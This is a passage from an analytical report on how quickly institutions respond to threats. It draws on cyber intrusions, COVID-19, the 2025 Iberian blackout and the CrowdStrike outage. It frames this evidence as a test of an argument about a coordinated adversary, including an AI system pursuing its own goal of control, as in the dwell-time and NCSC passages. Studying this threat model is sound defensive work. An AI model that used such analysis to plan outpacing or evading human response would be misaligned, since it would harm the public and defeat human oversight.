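Dwell time also bears on the low-bar argument's fourth premise, that the human response would come too late. An adversary seeking control would probably want to be inside many organizations before acting in any of them, and it would have to stay hidden in all of them until then. If each of 200 footholds has a 1 percent chance of being found each month, the chance that all 200 stay hidden for even one month is only 13 percent (0.99<sup>200</sup>). Yet Volt Typhoon has continued even though its victims have found many of its footholds, because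 finding one rarely exposes the rest. In the SolarWinds case, by contrast, every customer could look for the back door once FireEye had identified it. How soon defenders respond therefore depends heavily on whether they recognize that separate intrusions are part of the same campaign, which CISA at first failed to do with Salt Typhoon.

### What never gets into the record

Every figure on these intrusions comes from cases that somebody discovered, and most come from cases that somebody also chose to disclose. Michael Horka, Lumen's lead researcher on Silent Train, warned against treating his team's observations as "a complete census of Volt Typhoon activity". An intruder who is still undetected after six years in a network isn't counted in the median dwell time, so the published figures are probably too short.

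Undiscovered intrusions also distort how harmful intrusions appear. Suppose that attackers carry out 900 quiet intrusions and 100 disruptive ones, and that victims discover all of the disruptive ones but only a tenth of the quiet ones. The record will contain 190 intrusions, 53 percent of them disruptive, although the true share is 10 percent. However, some of the 810 undiscovered intrusions may be footholds that attackers are saving for later, in which case the harm has only been postponed.

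Failed attacks are even harder to count, because companies may not notice them and have little reason to report them. The reported success rate of four in five could therefore be much too high. If the Swiss attackers had made 100 attempts, and their victims had reported all four successes but only one of the 96 failures, the published count would be the same but the true success rate would be 4 percent. The smaller Swiss companies came forward voluntarily, which makes the sample even less representative. The four successes establish that AI agents can get into working organizations, but give almost no information about how often they succeed.

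The attackers' aims also limit the evidence. Salt Typhoon was spying, so its behavior doesn't show how much harm it could have done. The Iranian water attacks and NotPetya are more useful because the attackers intended damage, but the water attacks were opportunistic and NotPetya's makers could not control it. Volt Typhoon comes closest to a coordinated adversary that has prepared a disruptive attack on a whole country, but it has never carried one out. Its access might produce a few days of scattered outages, or something much worse if the management tools it has targeted would let it shut down many utilities at once.

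Past intrusions may remain as good a guide to human attackers even as those attackers adopt AI. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient, and to let them operate at a larger scale, without fundamentally changing their goals. That forecast covers states and criminals, whose goals have so far stopped well short of controlling the societies they attack. It would not apply to an AI system pursuing a goal of its own.

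## The response to COVID-19

A pandemic is hard to miss, unlike an intruder in a network. Nearly every government faced COVID-19 within the same few months, and public inquiries have since worked out what officials knew and when. Britain and the United States had unusually clear warnings, because both had recently rehearsed a pandemic and found themselves unready. A virus has no plan, so the pandemic is mainly evidence about how quickly institutions act on a warning.

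### Two rehearsals

Britain tested its readiness for a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, from October 18 to 20, 2016. In the scenario, described in Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), flu affected up to half the population and threatened to kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The exercise report, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released as evidence, concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. It drew 22 detailed lessons, including that Britain needed a single overall plan for running the response and a way to expand services quickly when demand rose.

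Accounts differ on what happened next. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* states that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each, though not necessarily to completion. Lambert, in *Video shows key UK official in 2016*, reports that the plans had failed the test and that nobody rewrote them. Peters, in *Lloyd*, reports evidence to the Inquiry that central government also kept the lessons secret from local councils. Officials later set aside some of the pandemic work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

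The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, came closer to the real pandemic. For four days in August 2019, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals responded to an imaginary flu that tourists had carried from China. The scenario's forecast was 586,000 American deaths.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was supposed to lead the response. But HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) explains that the department could not assign tasks to other departments and had no money to pay them. It would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and supplies. The country could not make enough masks, needles or drugs, and any delay in ordering would let other countries buy what was available. During the exercise, states did not know which channel to use to request help. HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency tracked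 the outbreak on separate computer systems, and each sent its own briefings to the White House.

The Trump administration did little about many of these lessons, according to a *New York Times* investigation reported by HuffPost. The first American case came five months after the exercise, too soon to build factories or change the law. The failure to act on older warnings is harder to excuse. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Historically Unprepared* (2022) reports that one of the department's two emergency funds had received no new money since 1999. Officials had also known for years that the national stockpile held only a small fraction of the protective equipment that health workers would need. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) describes a range of plans that several departments had drawn up together, but the government lacked the money, supplies and clear lines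 of authority to carry them out.

### The first months of 2020

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 30, 2019 | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learns of the outbreak from a public report |
| January 10, 2020 | China publishes the virus's genome |
| About January 20 | Doctors confirm the first US case |
| January 31 | The US declares a public health emergency and restricts travel from China |
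| Early February | The CDC sends out test kits, and some laboratories cannot get them to work |
| February 24 | The White House asks Congress for emergency money |
| February 28 | The CDC has distributed a working kit |
| March 5 | England has its first COVID-19 death |
| March 16 | The US begins its first nationwide effort to slow the spread, and the UK advises people to avoid contact |
| March 21 | The US signs its first large contracts for protective equipment |
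| March 23 | The UK orders a lockdown |

Ignorance explains only part of the delay. China withheld information, but in late January Chinese scientists warned the US deputy national security advisor to compare the outbreak to the 1918 flu pandemic, the worst on record, rather than the much smaller SARS outbreak of 2003. On February 9 a senior official at the Department of Veterans Affairs used public data to warn colleagues that the United States was only a couple of weeks behind China. The administration kept telling the public that the risk was low, and in early February it let the State Department ship 17.8 tons of donated protective equipment to China. These details come from the Senate committee's Democratic staff, who were investigating a Republican administration, so their judgments about blame deserve some caution, though the dates are easier to check.

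Heather Hallett, the chair of Britain's Covid inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month". Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired none of the government's emergency meetings that month and that work slowed during a school holiday.

The faulty American test shows that such delays can start well below presidents and prime ministers. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) traces the failure to a research laboratory with two or three scientists. The laboratory studied related viruses and had no procedures for manufacturing test kits, but the CDC assigned it to make one. On January 15 its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people. About 13 came, some part-time, so the scientist had to manage the project, work on every stage and write the procedures along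 the way.

Laboratory space was also short. A second CDC laboratory made both the test's ingredients and the viral material for checking it, a combination it normally avoided because one could contaminate the other. Staff used about four versions of the quality control procedures, and the CDC shipped the kits before it had finished checking them. Within days, some public health laboratories reported problems. CDC scientists eventually concluded that contamination had caused some false positives and that a design flaw might have caused others.

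Correcting the kits took about three weeks. The whole project was still fast by the CDC's past standards, since a working test was ready within two months of the genome's publication. The error did so much damage because the country relied on one small laboratory to track the epidemic and had almost no alternative. In January and February, Americans could get tested only with the flawed kits or at the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta, and only if they met narrow criteria. By February 29, the CDC had tested fewer than 1,200 people, though tens of thousands of Americans had probably caught the virus.

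Protective equipment went to the wrong places for a different reason. Until April 19, the national stockpile divided its supplies among the states by population instead of need. In March, New Jersey had a surge in cases but received less than 5 percent of the N95 masks it had requested, while North Dakota received more than 73,000 without asking for any. By the time the stockpile's managers changed the rule, they had given out everything they held for the states.

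### The price of a week

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report, on preparedness, in July 2024. According to the summary in Serjeants' Inn's *The Covid Inquiry has published its first in a series of reports* (2024), Britain had prepared only for flu, which was the wrong pandemic, and its emergency structures were too complex. VaccineNation's *UK COVID-19 Inquiry demands fundamental change* notes that this surprised people who had assumed Britain was among the world's best-prepared countries. Starmer (2024), by then prime minister, told Parliament that the Inquiry also blamed poor public services and a population already in poor health.

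The second report, published in November 2025, covers decision-making by the UK government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes all four responses as "too little, too late". By March 13, officials could see that there were several times more cases than they had estimated, but the mandatory lockdown did not begin for another ten days. If it had begun a week earlier, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by July 1. Hallett puts this reduction at 48 percent in her statement on the *Module 2 Report*.

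These figures closely match those in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), which models the epidemic in England's seven health regions. The model tracks how people of different ages catch the virus, fall ill, enter hospital and recover or die, and it treats care homes separately. The researchers fitted it to records of deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys, then reran it with different lockdown dates.

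| Start of first lockdown | Estimated deaths in England by July 1, 2020 | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date, March 23 | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Waiting another week would have caused about 84,000 additional deaths, far more than the 23,000 that acting a week earlier would have prevented. Each week of delay causes more deaths than the one before because infections multiply. If they double every four days, for example, they more than triple in a week.

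The Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modeling as fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They are right that the estimate is imprecise, since 23,000 is the middle of a wide range. It also assumes that people would have reduced their contacts just as much a week earlier, when fewer had died. The estimate stops at July 1, so it leaves out the second wave, which Knock and colleagues note could have been larger after an earlier lockdown unless the government also moved its autumn measures forward.

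But even the least favorable end of the range implies about 10,000 fewer deaths. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, which uses a separate and simpler model, gives a larger reduction of 34,000 deaths by June 1. It moves voluntary social distancing, not just the lockdown, a week earlier, which may explain part of the difference. In that model, the country also needs only 35 days of full lockdown instead of 69. Hallett similarly thought that if the milder restrictions of March 16 had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary.

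Ireland (2025), in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, puts the British death toll at 230,000. The 23,000 deaths that an earlier lockdown could have avoided are about a tenth of that total. A government that acted one week earlier would still have faced a catastrophe, and much of the remaining shortfall from optimal defense came from decisions made before 2020 and after July 2020.

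### Did preparation help?

Countries test for the virus and record deaths so differently that researchers prefer to count excess deaths, the number above what they would expect in normal years. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates about 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly one person in 530. That is nearly three times the number of deaths officially attributed to COVID-19. For those years, WHO's estimates are about 140 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year in the United States and 110 in Britain, and fewer deaths than normal in Australia and New Zealand. Burnet Institute's *Mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic in Australia* (2025) calculates that 55,000 more people would have died in Australia by the end of 2023 at British or American death rates.

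The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It ranked the United States first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th. Early studies found that countries with higher scores had more COVID-19 deaths, or at least no fewer, and critics concluded that the index measured the wrong things.

Differences in how countries record deaths and in how old their populations are could produce that result even if preparation works. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but one records 900 of those deaths and the other 200. The country with better records then looks four and a half times worse. Well-prepared countries are also usually rich, so their populations are older, and the virus was far more dangerous to the old. Knock and colleagues estimated that, early in England's epidemic, the virus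 killed about 0.6 percent of infected people in London and 1 percent nationally, partly because Londoners are younger.

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma et al., 2023) corrected for both problems by using excess deaths and adjusting for age. According to PHCC, a public health research group in New Zealand, the analysis covered 183 countries and the whole pandemic period. After the corrections, countries with higher scores had lower mortality, though the United States remained an exception.

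Some of the researchers came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index, so independent support matters. PHCC describes a later study that provides some. It found that higher scores on the index strongly predicted lower mortality in countries that are not islands, but the index was not a useful predictor for islands. Islands can close their borders, which counted for little in the index.

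On balance, the reanalysis is more convincing than the early studies because it removes two known errors. But an average result across 183 countries does not show that capacity is enough. The index measures what a country could do with its laboratories, plans and staff. Countries do not always use that capacity, and the GHS Index team's own research suggests that social and political factors matter too. The top-ranked country did badly, and that kind of shortfall is what "distance from optimal defense" means in the low-bar argument.

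### What worked

Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and that December Britain became the first country to approve a fully tested vaccine. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Scientists had spent years studying the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS, companies overlapped testing stages that they normally run one after another, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that vaccination prevented at least 14 million deaths in its first year.

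Vaccine development is what Varian calls a best-shot problem, in which the outcome depends on the most successful effort, so duplicated effort was an advantage. Merck and the University of Queensland both abandoned their vaccines, but this did little harm because other developers succeeded. The United States had no such backup for its test kit. Success in one country could not make up for failure in another when it came to distribution, because each country had to get doses to its own people. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

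Food and electricity supplies also held. Outbreaks closed American slaughterhouses in the spring of 2020, and beef and pork production fell by about 40 percent at worst, but it was close to normal by mid-June. Some electricity companies had control room staff live at work to avoid infection, and the power stayed on almost everywhere. This is good evidence that essential industries can improvise when workers are frightened and sometimes absent, but COVID-19 was a fairly mild test because most of the people it killed were past working age. A disease that killed many truck drivers and engineers might have had very different results, which matters for scenarios involving engineered pathogens.

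Some governments acted quickly from the start. South Korea confirmed its first case at about the same time as the United States. Within a week, officials asked private companies to make tests, and on February 4 they authorized the first test. By the end of that month, South Korea had tested tens of thousands of people. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. New Zealand closed its border on March 19, locked down six days later, and had eliminated local transmission by June.

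All three countries had advantages. New Zealand and Taiwan are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed. Earlier coronaviruses had also hit South Korea (MERS in 2015) and Taiwan (SARS in 2003) badly, and both countries had changed their laws and institutions afterwards. They seem to have learned more from real outbreaks than Britain did from a rehearsal. Still, all three governments knew roughly as much about the virus as everyone else, so their results are the best available estimate of what a prompt defense could have achieved elsewhere.

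### A second chance

By autumn 2020, Britain had plenty of tests and much better data, and scientists had long predicted a second wave. Hallett called the repetition of the earlier failures "inexcusable".

The four UK governments made separate decisions about the same virus, so their records can be compared. In England, ministers did not order a short lockdown in late September or early October, when it might have prevented or shortened the national one that began on November 5. Advisers told the Welsh government on October 5 that it needed tighter restrictions, but its two-week lockdown did not start until October 23. In Northern Ireland, where the governing parties disagreed, ministers chose four weeks of restrictions instead of the recommended six. They later let the restrictions lapse for a week, and cases rose by 25 percent. Scotland acted quickly against local outbreaks and avoided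 a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

England's November lockdown was weaker than its first. Knock and colleagues estimated that halfway through the November lockdown, each infected person passed the virus on to an average of 0.88 others, compared with 0.68 in April. Without the immunity people had gained from the first wave, the November figure would have been about 1.05, and the epidemic would probably have kept growing.

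Divided authority did harm when ministers had to agree before anyone could act, as in Northern Ireland, and when one government's delay could endanger its neighbors, since people constantly crossed the borders within Britain. It helped when a government or company could go ahead alone, as Scotland did that autumn and the vaccine developers did throughout. Forcing the devolved governments to follow the UK government might have helped Wales but would have held Scotland back. This is a problem for any simple version of the low-bar argument, which counts division as a weakness.

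All four governments were slow to learn from their earlier delays. They were slow again that winter, when a more contagious variant, Alpha, forced another lockdown in January 2021. Only after a year and three lockdowns in England, when the Delta variant appeared that spring, did they delay lifting restrictions to give more people time to get vaccinated. At the end of 2021 they still had no detailed plan for a variant that could escape the vaccines, and Hallett concluded that a more severe form of Omicron, the next variant, would have been disastrous.

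The speed of the response matters more to the low-bar argument than its eventual success. The United States took 55 days from its first confirmed case to its first nationwide measures, and the world waited eleven months for a vaccine. Institutions that learn at this rate can recover and defeat an opponent that takes years to do its damage, but most of the adaptation would come too late against one that needs only a few weeks. COVID-19 supports the claim that the first response is likely to be slow, but it gives no example of a society that lost the ability to respond at all.

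### Preparedness in 2026

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Hallett said of pandemics, "There will be a next time." Countries have since strengthened some defenses and dismantled others.

The main international gain is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which 124 countries voted to adopt in May 2025, with none against and 11 abstentions. Countries would share samples of dangerous viruses, and participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a fifth of their vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic. However, the negotiators left the rules for this exchange to a separate annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. The United States, which has the largest drug industry, is not taking part because it left WHO in January 2026.

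Britain has changed more in its planning. The Inquiry's recommendations include a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness, according to REHIS, the professional body for environmental health in Scotland. The government held a large exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025, and has formally responded to the second report's findings on decision-making (UK Government, 2026). After Cygnus, the better measure of progress will be how many of the lessons from Pegasus are put into practice before the next exercise.

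In the United States, some of the capacity that worked best is shrinking. In August 2025, HHS announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. The first COVID-19 vaccine that Britain approved used mRNA. Private companies can continue without the government, but in 2020 public money let them build factories before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

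The CDC has tried to correct the failings behind the faulty test. It told the HHS Office of Inspector General that it had written a plan for laboratory quality and published guidance on running laboratories in an emergency. But the office's recommendation that the CDC create policies and procedures for developing test kits was still open in an undated copy of the federal list of audit recommendations.

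## Blackouts and large software outages

The operators of Spain and Portugal's electricity grid had less than 90 seconds to respond when it began to fail on April 28, 2025, whereas governments had weeks to respond to COVID-19. Nobody had attacked the grid, the weather was mild and Spain was exporting electricity. Accidents like this are good evidence about disruption because investigators publish the details, including how long the repairs took.

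### Ninety seconds in Spain

A grid has to keep its voltage, which is roughly like the pressure in a water pipe, within narrow limits. When the voltage gets too high, power plants disconnect automatically to protect their equipment. Operators adjust the voltage through reactive power, energy that moves back and forth on the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Power plants and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

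The official investigation brought together 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describe how the failure spread:

1. Shortly after noon, the flow of power across the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. This left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose.
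2. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Their settings tied the reactive power they absorbed to the power they generated, so they absorbed less just when the grid needed them to absorb more.
3. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of the high voltage, and the grid lost another 355 MW of generation.
4. The lost plants were no longer absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. At 12:33:16, plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnected. Plants in several provinces, producing 928 MW, followed within two seconds.
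5. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. Automatic systems cut off some customers to balance supply and demand, but this could not bring the voltage down.
6. By 12:33:24, every link to France and Morocco had disconnected, and the whole system collapsed.

In the blackout in Spain and Portugal, the disconnections in steps 3 and 4 removed 2,010 MW, only about 8 percent of the 25,000 MW of scheduled demand reported by the German university FAU (2025). More than 50 million people lost power. Heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* gives a figure of about 60 million.

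The panel found no single cause, but many of the weaknesses it identified were mundane. Staff switched the shunt reactors by hand, and about 42 percent of the reactors' capacity was idle when the voltage began its final rise. Several large conventional plants often failed to provide the required voltage support and faced no financial penalty for this. Spain let its main lines run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 elsewhere in Europe, and some plants were not required to stay connected above 435. Others disconnected at voltages they were required to withstand. Rooftop solar panels, which the operators could not monitor or control, also disconnected.

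This supports the low-bar argument's first premise, that institutions defend themselves far below their potential. The panel's simulations indicate that more reactive power reserves could have prevented the collapse, and according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the technology for the recommended fixes already exists. A 2024 incident in southeastern Europe also had similar causes. However, no European grid had collapsed this way before. The automatic defenses worked as intended, but their designers had prepared mainly for a shortage of generation, much as Britain had prepared only for flu.

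Automatic disconnection spread the failure within Spain but kept it out of the rest of Europe. Apart from a brief disturbance in southwestern France, neighboring countries were almost unaffected.

### Getting the power back

| Time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:43 p.m. | Hernani, a substation near the French border, receives power from France |
| About 5 p.m. | Parts of ten Spanish regions have power |
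| About 6 p.m. | Parts of Madrid, Valencia, Murcia and Castile-La Mancha follow |
| 6:36 p.m. | Portugal reconnects to the European grid through Spain |
| 10 p.m. | Nearly half of the affected area is connected |
| 12:22 a.m. | Portugal's grid is fully back |
| 4 a.m. | All of Spain's transmission substations are back |
| 7 a.m. | 99.95 percent of Spanish demand is back |

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says the link with France allowed crews to begin restoring power at Hernani ten minutes after the collapse. Crews worked inward from the connections with France and Morocco. They also tried black starts, in which a power plant starts without outside electricity and then supplies a small area around it. Several failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those areas had to wait for power from neighboring areas. Phones failed at distribution companies and power plants, but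 the grid operators' phones kept working.

The North American blackout of August 14, 2003, affected about as many people, but power took longer to restore. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that 50 million people lost power, some for four days, and that the outage cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

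Computers at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, started failing at 2:14 p.m., nearly two hours before the 2003 blackout spread. OGJ's *Task force* (2004) lists the official causes as operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power. Operators in 2025 probably lacked the time that alert operators had in 2003 to prevent the worst, so the outcome depended on settings that somebody should have corrected months earlier.

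The Task Force's first recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, which Congress did in 2005. The European panel's recommendations are voluntary, and monitoring them is outside its mandate.

### One faulty update

Separate organizations that depend on the same software share a point of failure, and this dependence is harder to see than the connections in a power grid.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to Falcon, its program that watches computers for signs of attack. The update contained new information about threats, but a mistake in it made Windows computers crash, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. TechTarget reports that the failure halted airline services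 and disrupted healthcare organizations and government agencies.

The outage did so much harm, despite affecting a small percentage of computers, because CrowdStrike's customers included many companies that run critical services. Two rival airlines that both use Falcon may stop on the same morning, leaving neither able to carry the other's passengers, even though they have separate planes, staff and computers. These customers were not neglecting security, since they were paying for a well-regarded product.

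CrowdStrike found in its own review that a flaw in its testing software had let the faulty file through. The company had also sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first. It has since introduced gradual releases, but a security update that arrives slowly leaves computers unprotected for longer. The NCSC's advice to install patches within hours reduces the danger from attackers but leaves less time to catch a bad patch.

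CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but someone still had to restart most of the crashed machines individually in a special mode and delete the faulty file. If that took 15 minutes per machine, the repair required about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a thousand years of full-time work for one person. CrowdStrike nevertheless reported that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were running again within ten days. Divided responsibility sped up the repair because thousands of IT departments could work at the same time without waiting for a central authority.

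### The outages of November 2026

Several large organizations had serious computer failures between November 11 and 17, 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the explanations that officials and companies gave.

| Date | Organization | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer |
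| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A network malfunction, later traced to a new router |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance |

United Airlines and Marriott had problems too. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. An attacker did breach an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.

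Coincidence is a reasonable explanation, especially since a cluster of outages draws attention to minor ones. Trouble signing in to Marriott's website would not normally make national news. Still, four of the five outages in the table began when an organization changed its own systems. AI may be making such changes more frequent. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and the director of national intelligence said that patches for those flaws had left some NSA systems unable to restart. If AI finds flaws faster than organizations can safely repair them, defenders will cause more outages themselves.

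### Are some accidents inevitable?

The Iberian blackout fits the theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and no easy way to pause. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare.

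Perrow also thought such systems place conflicting demands on their managers. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tightly coupled systems need strict central procedures because there is no time to improvise. He thought no organization could fully meet both demands.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked instead why some organizations that do dangerous work rarely fail. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which they called high-reliability organizations. These organizations put safety ahead of output, trained constantly, kept backups and studied small mistakes. They also switched between the two styles of management that Perrow considered incompatible. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger on deck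 can stop a landing.

The two theories are hard to test against each other because a clean record could come from either skill or luck. For example, about 77 years of nuclear rivalry without an accidental war are statistically consistent with a risk of nearly 4 percent a year. The political scientist Scott Sagan therefore studied near-misses in the American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). These forces should have been a favorable case for the Berkeley researchers because they had enormous resources, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid mistakes.

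Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal to launch nuclear-armed fighters instead, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan also found that secrecy and fear of blame had kept the military from learning from such events, and he concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better.

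The evidence supports that conclusion, but not decisively, because someone did stop the planes at Volk Field, and a supporter of the Berkeley theory can count this as a success. Sagan's most convincing finding is that an organization can look much safer from outside than it is.

Airlines are the strongest evidence that institutions can prevent failures. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died per 13.7 million boardings worldwide from 2018 to 2022, compared with one per 350,000 from 1968 to 1977. With so many flights, luck cannot explain a 39-fold improvement. The industry has independent accident investigators and a reporting system, run by NASA in the United States, that gives crews some protection from punishment when they report their own mistakes.

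Even so, aviation's safety record has serious gaps. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of more than 15,000 close passes between airliners and helicopters near the airport over the previous three years, which nobody had acted on effectively.

The aviation industry can also learn from each accident, because one plane's crash does not bring down the others. A power grid is a single machine that rarely fails completely, so its operators have few chances to learn from such failures. The Berkeley methods therefore seem most likely to work against failures that happen often enough to study. A coordinated attack on a whole country would be new to everyone, so Perrow's pessimism seems more justified in that case.

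### Backups that fail together

Redundancy means having spare or alternative parts, so that a system keeps working when one fails. It worked at Spain's nuclear plants when the grid collapsed. Four reactors were generating at the time, according to the Spanish nuclear regulator, CSN (2026). Reactors need electricity for cooling even after they shut down, and each plant's diesel generators started automatically when the outside supply failed.

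The FAA's backups did not work as well. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports testimony by the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, that a technician tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October. On November 13 the technician tried again and forced the installation through, although a flaw in a fiber-optic line was still causing trouble. This set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line, and the flood spread across the network. Radar and communications became unreliable on both the primary and backup lines at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude flights.

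Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the FAA's contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while the router's maker said the device had worked as the installer configured it. Either way, the lines provided little redundancy against this fault because the same flood of messages could reach both.

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate how much this kind of dependence matters. Suppose each line is out of service 1 percent of the time, and one-tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables every line at once.

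| Number of lines | Chance that all are down, if failures are independent | Chance that all are down, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The second line still helps a great deal, but the third adds almost nothing. An organization that buys a third line without looking for shared causes of failure may believe it is a thousand times safer than it is.

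A backup can also create new dangers. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an enemy had destroyed the station. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed about seven miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but Sagan pointed out that if the plane had hit the station and a bomb had gone off, it would have looked like the attack the crew was there to confirm. The number of backups is therefore a poor measure of safety, although redundancy is usually still worth having, as the Spanish reactors show.

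### How long services can run by hand

Surveys of managers about how long they could cope without power or computers mostly measure confidence. Official exercises and reviews are better evidence, though governments do not cut power to a real city as a test.

Switzerland's national exercise of 2014 combined a pandemic with a long electricity shortage, and showed that crisis managers depended heavily on ordinary telephone and data networks. The government later planned a secure network that could run for two weeks without outside power. In the United States, federal regulators and NERC, which sets reliability rules for the grid, reviewed in 2017 whether a group of utilities could restart the grid without their control computers. They concluded that the utilities could, but more slowly and with many more people in the field. Those people would need working phones, and many Spanish companies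 had none during the 2025 blackout.

Hospitals can apparently manage for weeks without computers but only for days without electricity. After criminals disabled the computer systems of Ireland's public health service in May 2021, staff went back to paper and canceled many appointments. Full recovery took about four months. A 2011 study for the German parliament concluded that a blackout would seriously impair healthcare after 24 hours and that medical care would largely collapse within a week, even with help from the surrounding region. These estimates were based on expert judgment rather than measurement.

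Unlike a hospital or a water system, air traffic control can protect people by stopping operations. The FAA halted departures for more than four hours as a precaution. By its count, airlines canceled about 12,462 flights, not all of them because of the halt. This was costly, but the planes already in the air could land and the others were safe on the ground.

### Repairs under good conditions

In all these cases, repairs went quickly once crews knew what to do. The FAA's network stabilized as soon as L3Harris cut off the router in Arkansas and radar equipment in Texas. Much of the delay came from finding the source, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy criticized L3Harris for taking too long.

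The crews also had mostly undamaged equipment. Spanish power plants disconnected before the high voltage could wreck them, and the computers that CrowdStrike's update disabled needed no new parts. If the blackout had destroyed large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, Spain could not have restored its grid overnight. Ukraine's grid is a much harder test because crews there have to repair bombed equipment.

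Outside help mattered just as much. Spain's failed black starts delayed the recovery by only hours because neighboring areas could help restore power, and those areas could draw electricity from France and Morocco. Britain's target allows for worse conditions. From the end of 2026, its grid operator must be able to restore 60 percent of demand within 24 hours of a total shutdown, and all of it within five days.

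## Do failures against accidents predict failures against attackers?

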